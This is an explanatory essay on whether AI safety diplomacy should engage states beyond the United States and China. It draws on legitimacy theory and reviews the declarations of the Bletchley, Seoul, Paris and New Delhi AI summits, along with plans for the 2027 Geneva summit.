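# Legitimacy and broad international support as reasons to engage states outside the AI frontier in AI safety

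## The argument for engaging states outside the AI frontier

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence from doing serious harm through misuse, accident or the loss of human control over very capable systems. Part of that work is diplomatic, because companies sell AI models across borders and the damage from a bad failure would cross them too. Researchers and governments have proposed shared testing standards, a training halt (an agreed stop to training models above a set size or capability) and a verification regime (declarations, inspections and monitoring that let parties check that others keep an agreement).

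The companies that train the most capable AI models are currently American and Chinese, which makes the United States and China the frontier states and the other 191 members of the United Nations non-frontier states. Some researchers, diplomats and campaigners argue that an international agreement on AI safety will fail without broad support among the 191, and that governments and AI safety organisations have to earn this support now. Others reply that the United States and China will decide the outcome, and that the AI safety field is small and should focus its effort on them.

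### Four groups of states

The non-frontier states differ in how they could help or hinder an agreement. Chip suppliers make the specialised processors that AI models train and run on, or the machines and materials needed to produce them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, South Korean firms make much of the memory, and Taiwan, which has no seat at the United Nations, manufactures most of the leading processors. Other states, such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, host large data centres, many of which serve foreign companies.

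Diplomatically active middle powers influence AI governance by convening meetings and writing laws. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Canada, Britain, South Korea, the Netherlands and France have led AI initiatives that began in restricted groups and then opened to others, including China. "Middle power" has no settled definition, and a purely economic one would exclude some of the most active governments. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in its sample, and that Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

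The largest group is states with little compute, meaning few of the chips and data centres that AI requires. Most belong to the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, count more than 130 Global South countries, excluding China. These countries do not form a bloc. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, finds the term "Global South" useful for building solidarity but warns that it hides differences in regime, level of development and geopolitical interests. The groups also overlap, since South Korea and the Netherlands both supply chips and convene summits.

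Few of these states have played much part in AI diplomacy. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that seven of the 193 UN members had joined all seven of the main international AI initiatives and 118 had joined none. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, identifies the seven members as the G7. China had therefore not joined all seven initiatives, so the initiatives that left out most of the developing world did not all include both frontier states.

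### Legitimacy and buy-in

Advocates of wider participation often say that it would make an agreement more legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which covers issuing rules and penalizing violations. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. Behaviour depends on this belief, but the belief can be mistaken, so evidence that governments accept an institution does not show that they ought to.

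Buchanan and Keohane also distinguish legitimacy from self-interest. A club member who has agreed to the club's rules has a reason to follow each of them, whether or not she thinks it is a good rule. Buchanan and Keohane call this a content-independent reason, and they expect support based on such reasons to be steadier than support based on interest or fear, because interests change and threats lose credibility. This matters for a training halt, which a government might favour in the month after an accident and resent two years later, when the next model is expected to bring growth.

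Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of states, however many, is not enough to give an institution the right to rule. Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to confer, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. Even a weak democracy's consent may be hardly voluntary if staying out would seriously harm it. Under their standard, an institution presumptively needs the ongoing consent of rights-respecting democracies. It must also not persist in serious injustice, must do better than the feasible alternatives, and must live up to its own stated purposes. It also needs ways to answer to people whom the consent of democracies leaves out. By this standard, a body run by two great powers would not be illegitimate merely because it is small, but it would owe outsiders some real means of holding it to account.

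Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, draws a second distinction, between input legitimacy, which comes from participation and depends on decisions responding to the preferences of the people who live under them, and output legitimacy, which depends on solving those people's common problems. A small coalition would struggle to earn legitimacy for a training halt through results alone, because success would mean that a disaster did not occur, and sceptics could always say that it never would have. Scharpf adds that the need for justification grows with the importance of the interests that a policy overrides. A halt would therefore need much more justification than a shared testing standard, because it would override major interests of the frontier states, and to a poor country it could look like a ban on catching up.

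Buy-in, as distinct from legitimacy, is a state's willingness to join an agreement, comply with it and help to pay for or enforce it. Belief in an institution's authority is one source of buy-in. Money, technology and the threat of lost trade are others, and a government may respect a treaty body and still not pay its dues. Much of what developing countries ask for is material. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager et al., 2024) treats a say in governance and access to the technology as a pair. It acknowledges that this is difficult for frontier states because the same models have civilian and military uses, so wider access can also spread dangerous capabilities. It suggests aligning the interests of the two sides, designing institutions for participation and building in assurances of safe use. The material benefit offered is usually capacity-building, meaning the money, training, equipment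 and expertise that let a state test, use and regulate AI itself.

### Five reasons and a premise about time

The argument for engagement has three premises. The first is that preventing catastrophic harm from AI will take an international agreement. The second is that such an agreement will need states other than the United States and China, or that its parties will owe those states something. The third is that those states' support and competence take years to build. It follows that this work has to begin before an agreement is in sight. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, for which its defenders give five different reasons, often together in the same article.

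The coverage reason is the claim that an agreement fails if the activity it restricts can move to a state outside it. Chesterman, a legal scholar who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, thinks this is perhaps the strongest argument for wider involvement. He compares AI with pandemics, terrorism and cybersecurity, where one gap can undo everyone else's efforts. Adan's essay *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written before the first AI safety summit in 2023, gives the example of a biological design tool that helps people build weapons. If one country fails to stop its publication, every country is exposed. How many states an agreement must cover depends on the activity. Such tools need little compute, and Adan notes that many countries may already have the resources to build them, but training a frontier model needs a very large data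 centre, which few countries have. The coverage reason is therefore strong for a halt to large training runs but applies to few states, though it would apply to more as training became cheaper.

The compliance argument is that states follow rules more readily when they helped make them. Adan calls early inclusion "a form of diplomatic capital" and warns that agreements drafted without developing countries can lock in a framing that repels them later, for instance by emphasizing the dangers of spreading technology without addressing development. Her historical evidence is weaker than her reasoning. She cites the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement as projects that seem to have faltered because they excluded other countries. But the investment talks, held among the rich countries of the OECD, ended in 1998 after France withdrew, and the European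 Parliament voted down the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012. Mistrust among excluded countries may have contributed, but the decisive refusals came from inside the negotiating groups.

Governments that are willing to comply also need the ability to do so. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) write from Southeast Asia about regulators who cannot evaluate a frontier model and judges who cannot rule on an automated decision. They argue that these gaps weaken detection and response for everyone, because companies deploy the same systems worldwide. This is a better-grounded form of the compliance argument because it does not depend on a theory about how governments feel when they are left out.

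One reason to engage these states is their voting power at the UN. Bąk and colleagues describe the UN as the only forum in which every country has an equal seat, and the more than 130 countries of the Global South are a large majority there. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five four years earlier, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). This voting power matters only if an agreement needs a vote. General Assembly resolutions on AI do not bind states, and two governments can sign a treaty with each other without other countries' approval, but votes do matter for a UN mandate, a UN budget or a treaty that aims at worldwide membership.

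One reason to seek broad support is that it puts pressure on the frontier states themselves. Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, a Nairobi research programme on the risks of AI. Abungu and colleagues worry mainly that poor countries cannot protect themselves at home, because users can get round a national block and the data centres that run the models may be abroad. That leaves influence over the developers, so they recommend that like-minded countries form coalitions to press the leading companies and Western governments, and that researchers and civil society groups press them too. Png cites scholarship finding that developing countries are a real but neglected source of global norms, both through their own ideas and through their power to block lopsided proposals. Adan argues that Western neglect would cede these countries to China, which was courting their governments through infrastructure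 lending and the BRICS group of emerging economies.

There is little evidence that pressure works on AI. Autonomous weapons reached the agenda of a UN weapons convention in 2014, but Chesterman observes that states' willingness to accept even non-binding commitments has tended to fall as their capacity to deploy such weapons rises. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly, where 128 delegations had raised AI, that the technology's risks were vastly overblown.

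The fairness argument is that people exposed to a risk have a right to a say in it, whatever the effect on safety. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, made this argument to the Security Council in September 2026, saying that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Abungu and colleagues expect highly capable AI to do the most harm to countries that depend on cheap labour for export, have weak institutions or suffer recurring wars, and they regard mass death there as especially unjust if it came from technology that mainly benefited others.

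Fairness can remain a reason to engage states outside the AI frontier even if every other reason fails. Suppose that the United States and China could stop all dangerous training by themselves, that no other country could host it, that no vote were needed, and that foreign opinion moved neither government. The arguments from coverage, compliance, voting and pressure would then no longer apply. But people in Kinshasa would still live with the consequences of what the two governments chose, and this would still give them a claim to a say, whether or not their support was useful.

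It is less clear what the claim demands and who bears the duty to meet it. A say could mean a vote, a right to information or a hearing, and Png describes a "paradox of participation" in which institutions add seats while the power to set agendas stays where it was. Buchanan and Keohane use the phrase "duty dumping" for assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the means and nobody else is acting. An AI safety charity could fairly answer that inclusion is primarily the responsibility of the governments that hold the meetings. If including more states delayed a halt, the delay would also harm the people whom inclusion was meant to serve.

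The five reasons favour engaging different states. Coverage of a training halt depends on the states that host data centres or supply chips, so Malaysia's participation would be worth more than that of fifty states without a large data centre. Compliance adds the states whose customs officers and regulators would have duties under the agreement. In a vote, each state counts regardless of its compute, which favours engaging the many states that have little. Pressure has to come from middle powers with markets or alliances that a frontier state values. Fairness favours the states that are most exposed to the risks and have the least say. Training regulators in West Africa would do little for coverage but might help with compliance and fairness, so a funder who supports engagement in general still has to choose which reasons to act on.

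The last premise of the argument is that trust and capacity take years to build, so engagement must begin early. Abungu and colleagues urged governments to act while highly capable AI was still in development, because in December 2024 they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had yet investigated the use of AI in its own society. Encode Justice (2025), a youth advocacy group, asked for a study within six months of the obstacles to AI safety institutes in the Global South, and for plans to implement its findings within two years. The premise is plausible for skills, since inspectors take a long time to train. It is weaker for trust, because governments change and goodwill earned from one minister may not pass to the next. The fairness reason doesn't depend on this premise, because any claim people have to a say already applies.

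### The case for concentrating on the frontier states

The case against broad engagement starts from the concentration of AI capability in a few states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to halt the advance towards AI far beyond human ability. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, because any agreement requires their participation. Other states could join the council if they have significant power or specific leverage over AI development, but the paper argues that an agreement with fewer parties is more responsive. This accepts the coverage reason for engaging chip suppliers and perhaps data-centre hosts, so the disagreement is over the remaining states, of which there are well over a hundred. Chesterman is sympathetic to wider involvement but strengthens the objection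 by pointing out that a few companies in a few jurisdictions make many of the decisions that matter, such as what to build and when to release it, which leaves even most governments as bystanders.

The case against engagement also rests on scarce resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States should concentrate its effort mainly at home, because chances for international cooperation will be brief and it will be best able to seize them if it already has rules that demonstrably work. Money and people spent on persuading 191 governments are not available for that work. Resources are even scarcer in the states to be engaged. *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People* estimates that no more than about ten people do AI safety work in Africa, most of them alongside other jobs, and Abungu and colleagues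 acknowledge that governments there lack expertise and funds and have many other priorities. Advocates of engagement can respond that this scarcity is a reason to invest, since early funding in a neglected field may achieve more than additional funding in a crowded one, though neither side has measured the difference.

In 2024 Abungu and colleagues expected AI to outperform people at a wide range of economically useful tasks within five to ten years. The expert group on autonomous weapons has met every year since 2017 and, in Chesterman's judgement, has made halting progress at best. If engagement needs a long lead time and AI advances that fast, engagement that starts now could mature after the decisions it was meant to shape. The need for lead time would then weaken the case for engagement. Chesterman also thinks that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. Prepared governments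 might act faster in a crisis, or the crisis might persuade governments to act without any earlier engagement.

Finally, broad participation tends to dilute what a forum can agree on. Scharpf notes that each added veto position in a national constitution lowers the capacity to act, and this applies with more force to a forum that works by consensus. Bąk and colleagues support the UN's dialogue on AI but warn against another forum that produces only minimal agreed language for each country to interpret alone. Broad participation can also change the subject. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) objects that calls to align safety testing assume that countries already agree on what safety is. Many governments would put lost jobs, online abuse of women or the exclusion of their languages ahead of rogue AI. Someone concerned about extinction would see a focus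 on these issues as drift, but they are the reason those governments would attend.

Sceptics can favour starting with a small group and still accept wide membership later. Adan sets out this view before answering it, and gives two precedents. Governments elsewhere copied the European Union's data protection law, and a global minimum tax that began among the OECD and the G20 grew to more than 130 countries. She answers that an early text may fix terms that later entrants will not accept. The precedents also depended on incentives, since foreign firms wanted European customers. It is uncertain what would persuade states to join a training halt, though access to chips is one possibility. Chesterman recalls that governments deliberately took the opposite approach in human rights, beginning with commitments that many states took part in but that required little of them.

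Which sequence suits AI depends on how agreements gain members, and past negotiations can help show this. For each one, it helps to know which states had to join for the agreement to work, as distinct from those that were welcome but not essential, and what persuaded them, whether a share in the drafting, money and technology, fear of losing trade, or conviction. It also helps to know how long the process took from the first approach to a working system, since the lead-time premise is a claim about how many years this takes. Finally, it matters which obligations the negotiators softened, postponed or dropped in exchange for broad membership, to keep the last signatories from leaving.

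## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits have already tested part of this argument. Four were held between November 2023 and February 2026, and the number of states signing the main declaration rose from 28 at the first to 90 at the fourth. Over the same period the subject moved from catastrophic risk to economic development, and the declaration with the most signatures contains the least about safety. The declarations are not binding, but they show what governments were willing to sign and which other governments they were willing to sign it with.

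### Four hosts and their guests

Britain convened the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives its purpose as identifying "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Twenty-eight states and the European Union took part, including frontier states and developing countries such as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but Russia did not.

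In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the participants acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also mentioned the problem of keeping such systems under human control. They promised only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which could differ between countries. They placed a particularly strong responsibility on developers. They briefly mentioned developing countries, welcoming policies that could help them build AI capacity, but offered no money for this. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, add that governments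 and companies agreed at Bletchley to state-led testing of next-generation models before release.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 and split the guests into two tiers. On the first day, the leaders of ten states and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 states and the EU signed a separate statement. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives both counts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ten states were the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore, all of them rich countries. Their leaders affirmed the need to "actively include" a wide range of voices in discussions of AI governance, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

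The ministers at Seoul came from a more varied group of countries than the leaders. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, among others. It does not list Brazil or China, which had signed at Bletchley. Singh and colleagues count India among Seoul's notable omissions, which is true of the leaders' declaration but not of the ministers' statement.

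These smaller groups agreed on the most specific safety language of the series. The ministers described severe risks from models that could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight, and considered the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards. Sixteen companies from several regions signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, even though the Chinese government signed neither of the summit's main texts. The companies promised to publish frameworks for assessing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves.

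When France hosted the summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, it renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened its remit. The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of signatories, refers to participants from over 100 countries. Fifty-eight states signed it, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The statement's priorities were access, openness, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration. The signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul as essential to cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, but they did not mention catastrophic harm. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was the threat to information integrity. The statement contained no new company commitments on safety.

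China signed the Paris summit's statement, but the United States and Britain refused, for opposing reasons. Singh and colleagues quote the British government's complaint that the statement lacked "clarity on global governance"; it also said the text did not go far enough on national security. The American position has to be inferred from Vice President J. D. Vance's speech, which urged governments to focus on AI's opportunities and warned that excessive European regulation could impede innovation. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) quotes his phrase "hand-wringing about safety". A stronger passage on security might have won Britain's signature, but probably not that of the United States. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

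India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, was the first in the series held in a developing country and by far the largest. Attendance estimates range from 300,000 (Brookings) to about 600,000 (Singh and colleagues). More than 100 countries sent delegations, and 22 heads of state or government attended. India wanted to shift attention from who builds the most capable model to what people could do with AI in farming, health care and schools, and to show that a developing country could offer a "third way" between the large AI powers. The summit's declaration covers seven themes, from skills to energy efficiency, and does not contain the word "safety". Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" names no particular danger. It says a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" is important and recognises voluntary industry measures, technical solutions, policy frameworks that leave room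 for innovation, and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks.

Press reports give different numbers of signatory governments, partly because the list kept growing and partly because reporters counted countries and organisations together. On 21 February the Indian government announced 88 endorsements, which Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organisations. Three days later IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, which made 89 countries and the two organisations, although some later accounts give the total as 91 countries. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 entries: 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Colombia seems to have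 been the last state to join, since it is missing from both the IANS report and an earlier list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The United States and China are on all the lists, which makes New Delhi the only summit besides Bletchley whose declaration both frontier states signed.

India also obtained two voluntary commitments from companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Thirteen developers signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian firm Sarvam, and IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names three more Indian participants: BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket. Under one commitment, companies will analyse how people use their systems and publish the findings in anonymous, aggregated form, so that governments can see how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity.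 The Asia Group, a consultancy, gives the next summit as the deadline in *India's AI Trajectory* and expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme under which developers disclose how they manage risks.

The other commitment is to strengthen model testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* welcomes it as a big advance, because models do not work equally well across the world's 7,000 or so languages and current evaluations miss much of the difference. This has some bearing on safety, since a company that has tested its model's refusals mostly in English may not know how the model answers a dangerous request in Swahili or Bengali. But the stated purpose is reliability and wider access, and neither commitment concerns severe harm. In Seoul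 the companies had at least named circumstances in which they would hold a model back, whereas nothing in the New Delhi commitments could delay a release.

### What governments agreed to

The table compares the four summits on the points most relevant to the case for engagement. The Seoul column combines the leaders' declaration with the ministers' statement.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
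|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | 28 states and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Leaders: 10 states and the EU. Ministers: 27 states and the EU | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 states, the EU and one UN agency |
| **Severe harm** | "Catastrophic" harm possible, deliberate or unintentional | Severe risks from weapons assistance and from systems that evade oversight | No mention; "questions of safety" in a list of topics | No mention; "potential security aspects" |
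| **Testing** | Developers to test their models; governments to build their own testing ability | Safety institutes to cooperate; work on thresholds for severe risk | Support for audit capacity only | Voluntary collection of shared tools and benchmarks |
| **Access** | General aim of bridging the digital divide | General aim of sharing AI's benefits | Public-interest AI platform; open models | Voluntary charter on access to AI resources |
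| **Funding** | None pledged | None pledged | New platform and incubator, no sum given | None pledged |
| **Capacity-building** | Welcome for policies that help developing countries | Cooperation with developing countries on research and skills | "Need and urgency" of assisting developing countries | Voluntary principles and handbooks on training |

Access and capacity-building take up far more of the last two texts than of the first, yet none of the four contains a sum of money. The money discussed in New Delhi was commercial investment. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that India's electronics minister expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Much of it would come from Indian conglomerates, and nearly all of the projects it lists are in India. Microsoft said it was on pace to invest $50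 billion across the Global South by 2030, but this is a business plan that it can revise. Nolan also observes that the declaration avoids the fact that a handful of economies and companies hold the computing power, data and expertise needed for frontier models. Governments that came to New Delhi for access to these resources left with a voluntary charter, endorsed by 25 countries and organisations.

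### Why the agenda moved

Each host set the agenda for its own reasons. Britain wanted a leading role in frontier safety and had the expertise for it. France used its summit to promote open models and energy-efficient AI. India wanted investors, and it announced a target of 100,000 AI processors in its national computing pool by the end of 2026. The agenda began to widen in May 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, which fits this explanation well. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) included the two new aims in its title. A host can add topics fairly easily, but it can drop a topic that earlier summits treated as urgent only if the guests accept this.

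Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, too late to have shaped a programme that France had been preparing for months, and his government refused to sign the resulting statement. That statement has a paragraph on trust and safety and backs a dialogue and a scientific panel at the United Nations. The change of government may do more to explain why the New Delhi declaration, which the United States signed, has no such paragraph and does not back the dialogue or the panel. The word "voluntary" occurs once in the Paris statement and ten times in the New Delhi declaration.

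Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings infers from the American signature that Washington might accept cooperation if it is voluntary and non-binding. India had similar preferences, and without the negotiating drafts it is impossible to tell whether American diplomats asked for the omissions or Indian diplomats anticipated what they wanted.

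Countries in the Global South wanted better access to AI. Brookings attributes the summits' new focus to a widespread wish to take part in AI and a fear that cost, regulation or badly adapted systems would shut countries out. The UN Secretary-General warned in a speech against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". Consistent with this demand, the number of African signatories rose from three at Bletchley to seven in Paris and twelve in New Delhi. The demand explains why access and skills came onto the agenda, but not why catastrophic risk left it. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda had accepted the Bletchley wording on catastrophic risk in 2023, and nothing in the published record shows any of them asking the later hosts to remove it.

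India's claim to speak for developing countries also has limits. Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies, signed in Paris but are not on the New Delhi list, and neither is the African Union Commission. The lists don't include reasons for absences, which may reflect disagreement or only administrative delay.

The remaining possibility is that support for the first agenda was thin from the start, and the evidence for this is fairly good. At Bletchley the governments agreed that catastrophe was possible but did not agree to do anything specific to prevent it. Only ten states signed the leaders' declaration six months later. Of the 28 states at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye went on to endorse the New Delhi declaration, so the governments that dropped the subject were largely the ones that had raised it. Britain, the clearest case, turned down the Paris statement because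 it covered national security too little, then signed a New Delhi text that covers it even less. British ministers may have reasonably thought that their institute and their talks with companies mattered more than the wording of a communiqué. If so, they saw little value in declarations as a tool of safety policy.

The hosts' interests best explain what each summit added. Thin support explains why so few governments resisted what was dropped, and American hostility to global governance is a likely but unproven reason the last text contains so little. Demand from developing countries gave France and India a good argument for the additions, but it is the weakest of the four explanations for what was dropped.

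### Observers in New Delhi

People who attended the summit disagreed about whether safety had dropped off the agenda. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that delegates in the corridors had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome. Some policymakers said the event often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about uncontrolled AI, thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

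Others saw cooperation on safety continue under different names. Casovan, who runs an AI governance centre at a professional association for privacy specialists, had not expected so much talk of global cooperation and shared tools. In *Outcomes of the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), she says it "almost seemed like a shift back" to the discussions at Bletchley. Brookings titles one section of its account "AI safety abides" and cites sessions on model testing and company disclosure. Singh and colleagues note that the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of testing and evaluation resources for the Global South. The declaration appears to include the same project under the name Trusted AI Commons.

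Brakel was judging the official documents and Casovan the conversations, so both may be right. The documents matter more to the argument for engagement, because governments can hold each other to a written text but not to informal conversations. The shared store of tests is a partial exception. It would give a regulator in Dhaka or Nairobi something to work with if somebody pays to maintain it, but the declaration does not identify a funder.

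### The report and the institutes

Two products of the safety agenda have continued even as the summits turned to other subjects. One is the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the available safeguards work. Britain commissioned it after Bletchley, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version came out in time for Seoul, the first full edition shortly before Paris and the second just before New Delhi, where Bengio presented it. Brookings finds the second edition concrete about testing methods and the readiness of institutions, including those in the Global South, and open about uncertainty and gaps in the evidence. The second edition covers "if-then" commitments, under which a developer agrees in advance on the safeguards it will add if a model shows a dangerous capability.

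The International AI Safety Report originated in Britain, but thirty governments nominated experts to the advisory panel for its first full edition, including those of Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. These governments did not have to endorse the findings or change any policy, which probably made it easy to take part. The report has given officials outside the frontier states a common account of risks that most of them cannot measure for themselves, and it has continued through changes of host, government and political fashion. The United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel.

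The other product is the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models and study their risks. Britain, the United States and others founded theirs around the time of Bletchley. The ten leaders and the EU agreed to coordinate work on the science of AI safety in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya was the only developing country among them, and neither China nor India was included.

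In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its title as Washington had done with its own institute. Brookings reported after the New Delhi summit that the American institute was still convening the group. Joint testing of models is slow, technical work that needs skilled staff and access to the companies, so a small membership has practical advantages. It also leaves this work with almost no connection to the ninety governments that signed in New Delhi. Kenya's membership is the best evidence from the series that a developing country will take on safety work when it has a place in the group, but it is one case.

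### More signatures and weaker texts

Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in each declaration and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The number of states signing was 28, 10, 58 and 90 respectively. Broader support therefore came with weaker content, most visibly between Seoul and Paris. But four summits, each with a different host, are too few to establish a cause. Counting references is also a crude measure of content, since the ministers' statement in Seoul had fewer signatories than the Paris declaration but went into much more detail about which dangers were severe.

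The developing countries did not necessarily dilute the text. The Paris statement, which Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya signed and the United States did not, kept its passage on safety and its support for the UN process. The New Delhi text included neither. Many more developing countries signed it, but so did the United States, which had openly rejected global governance of AI. The government with the most to gain from vague wording was probably the United States, a frontier state that any agreement would need anyway, rather than a reluctant small state, which is the usual worry about broad forums. Sceptics of broad engagement could fairly take this as support for their view that Washington decides the outcome.

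The summits provide little evidence that the inclusion agenda won support for safety. The texts contained no rules to comply with and required no funding from signatories. The 39 states that signed in New Delhi but not in Paris include the United States and Britain, and the other 37 accepted a text on skills, access and efficiency. Their signatures are not evidence that they would accept a training halt or admit inspectors.

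The signatory lists look slightly better if we count only the states that matter for coverage, the chip suppliers and data-centre hosts. South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates signed at all four summits, counting the ministers' statement in Seoul. Malaysia and Taiwan are on none of the lists.

Meanwhile the United States was winning support for other purposes by offering things that governments wanted. In New Delhi Kratsios promoted a programme to help partner countries build "sovereign" AI on American chips, cloud services and models, and several American agencies opened new channels to finance the exports. On the margins of the summit India, a large state outside the AI frontier, joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for secure semiconductor supply chains that aims to counter Chinese AI efforts. Across the four summits, a seat at the table and a share of the agenda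 did not by themselves produce support for safety rules. It is unclear whether offering access to technology and financing in return for a commitment on safety would have done so, because no government at the summits made such an offer.

The summits provide no evidence on the compliance reason, since there were no rules to comply with. They give more support to the fairness reason. In New Delhi, a developing country chaired the meeting and chose its themes, and the states that attended could raise their concerns about jobs, languages and cost. But they gained no say over what the leading companies train or release, the decisions that expose them to the gravest risks.

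### Geneva and after

Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, 2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the CERN physics laboratory until 2025, to prepare the summit, and plans to consult governments, companies, researchers and civil society beforehand.

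The minister responsible, Albert Rösti, has kept expectations low. He wants to promote Switzerland as a location for AI companies and make progress on international cooperation, and he favours only minimal regulation. According to Cash's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026), the government has set aside six million francs and is inviting the ministers in charge of AI rather than heads of state, because it hopes for more concrete discussions. He also wants the hosts of earlier summits to attend. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reports that the goal is a joint declaration that governments would develop further a year later.

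In October 2026, members of all six groups in the Swiss parliament called on the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the 2027 Geneva summit, with more money and an explicit aim of verifiable results, as Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reported. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member who backs the motion, writes in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the government hesitated at first but now recommends accepting it. He wants countries to negotiate rules for the most dangerous AI in Geneva, as they do for large banks in Basel, and he wants Switzerland to build an independent testing body whose findings other countries would trust.

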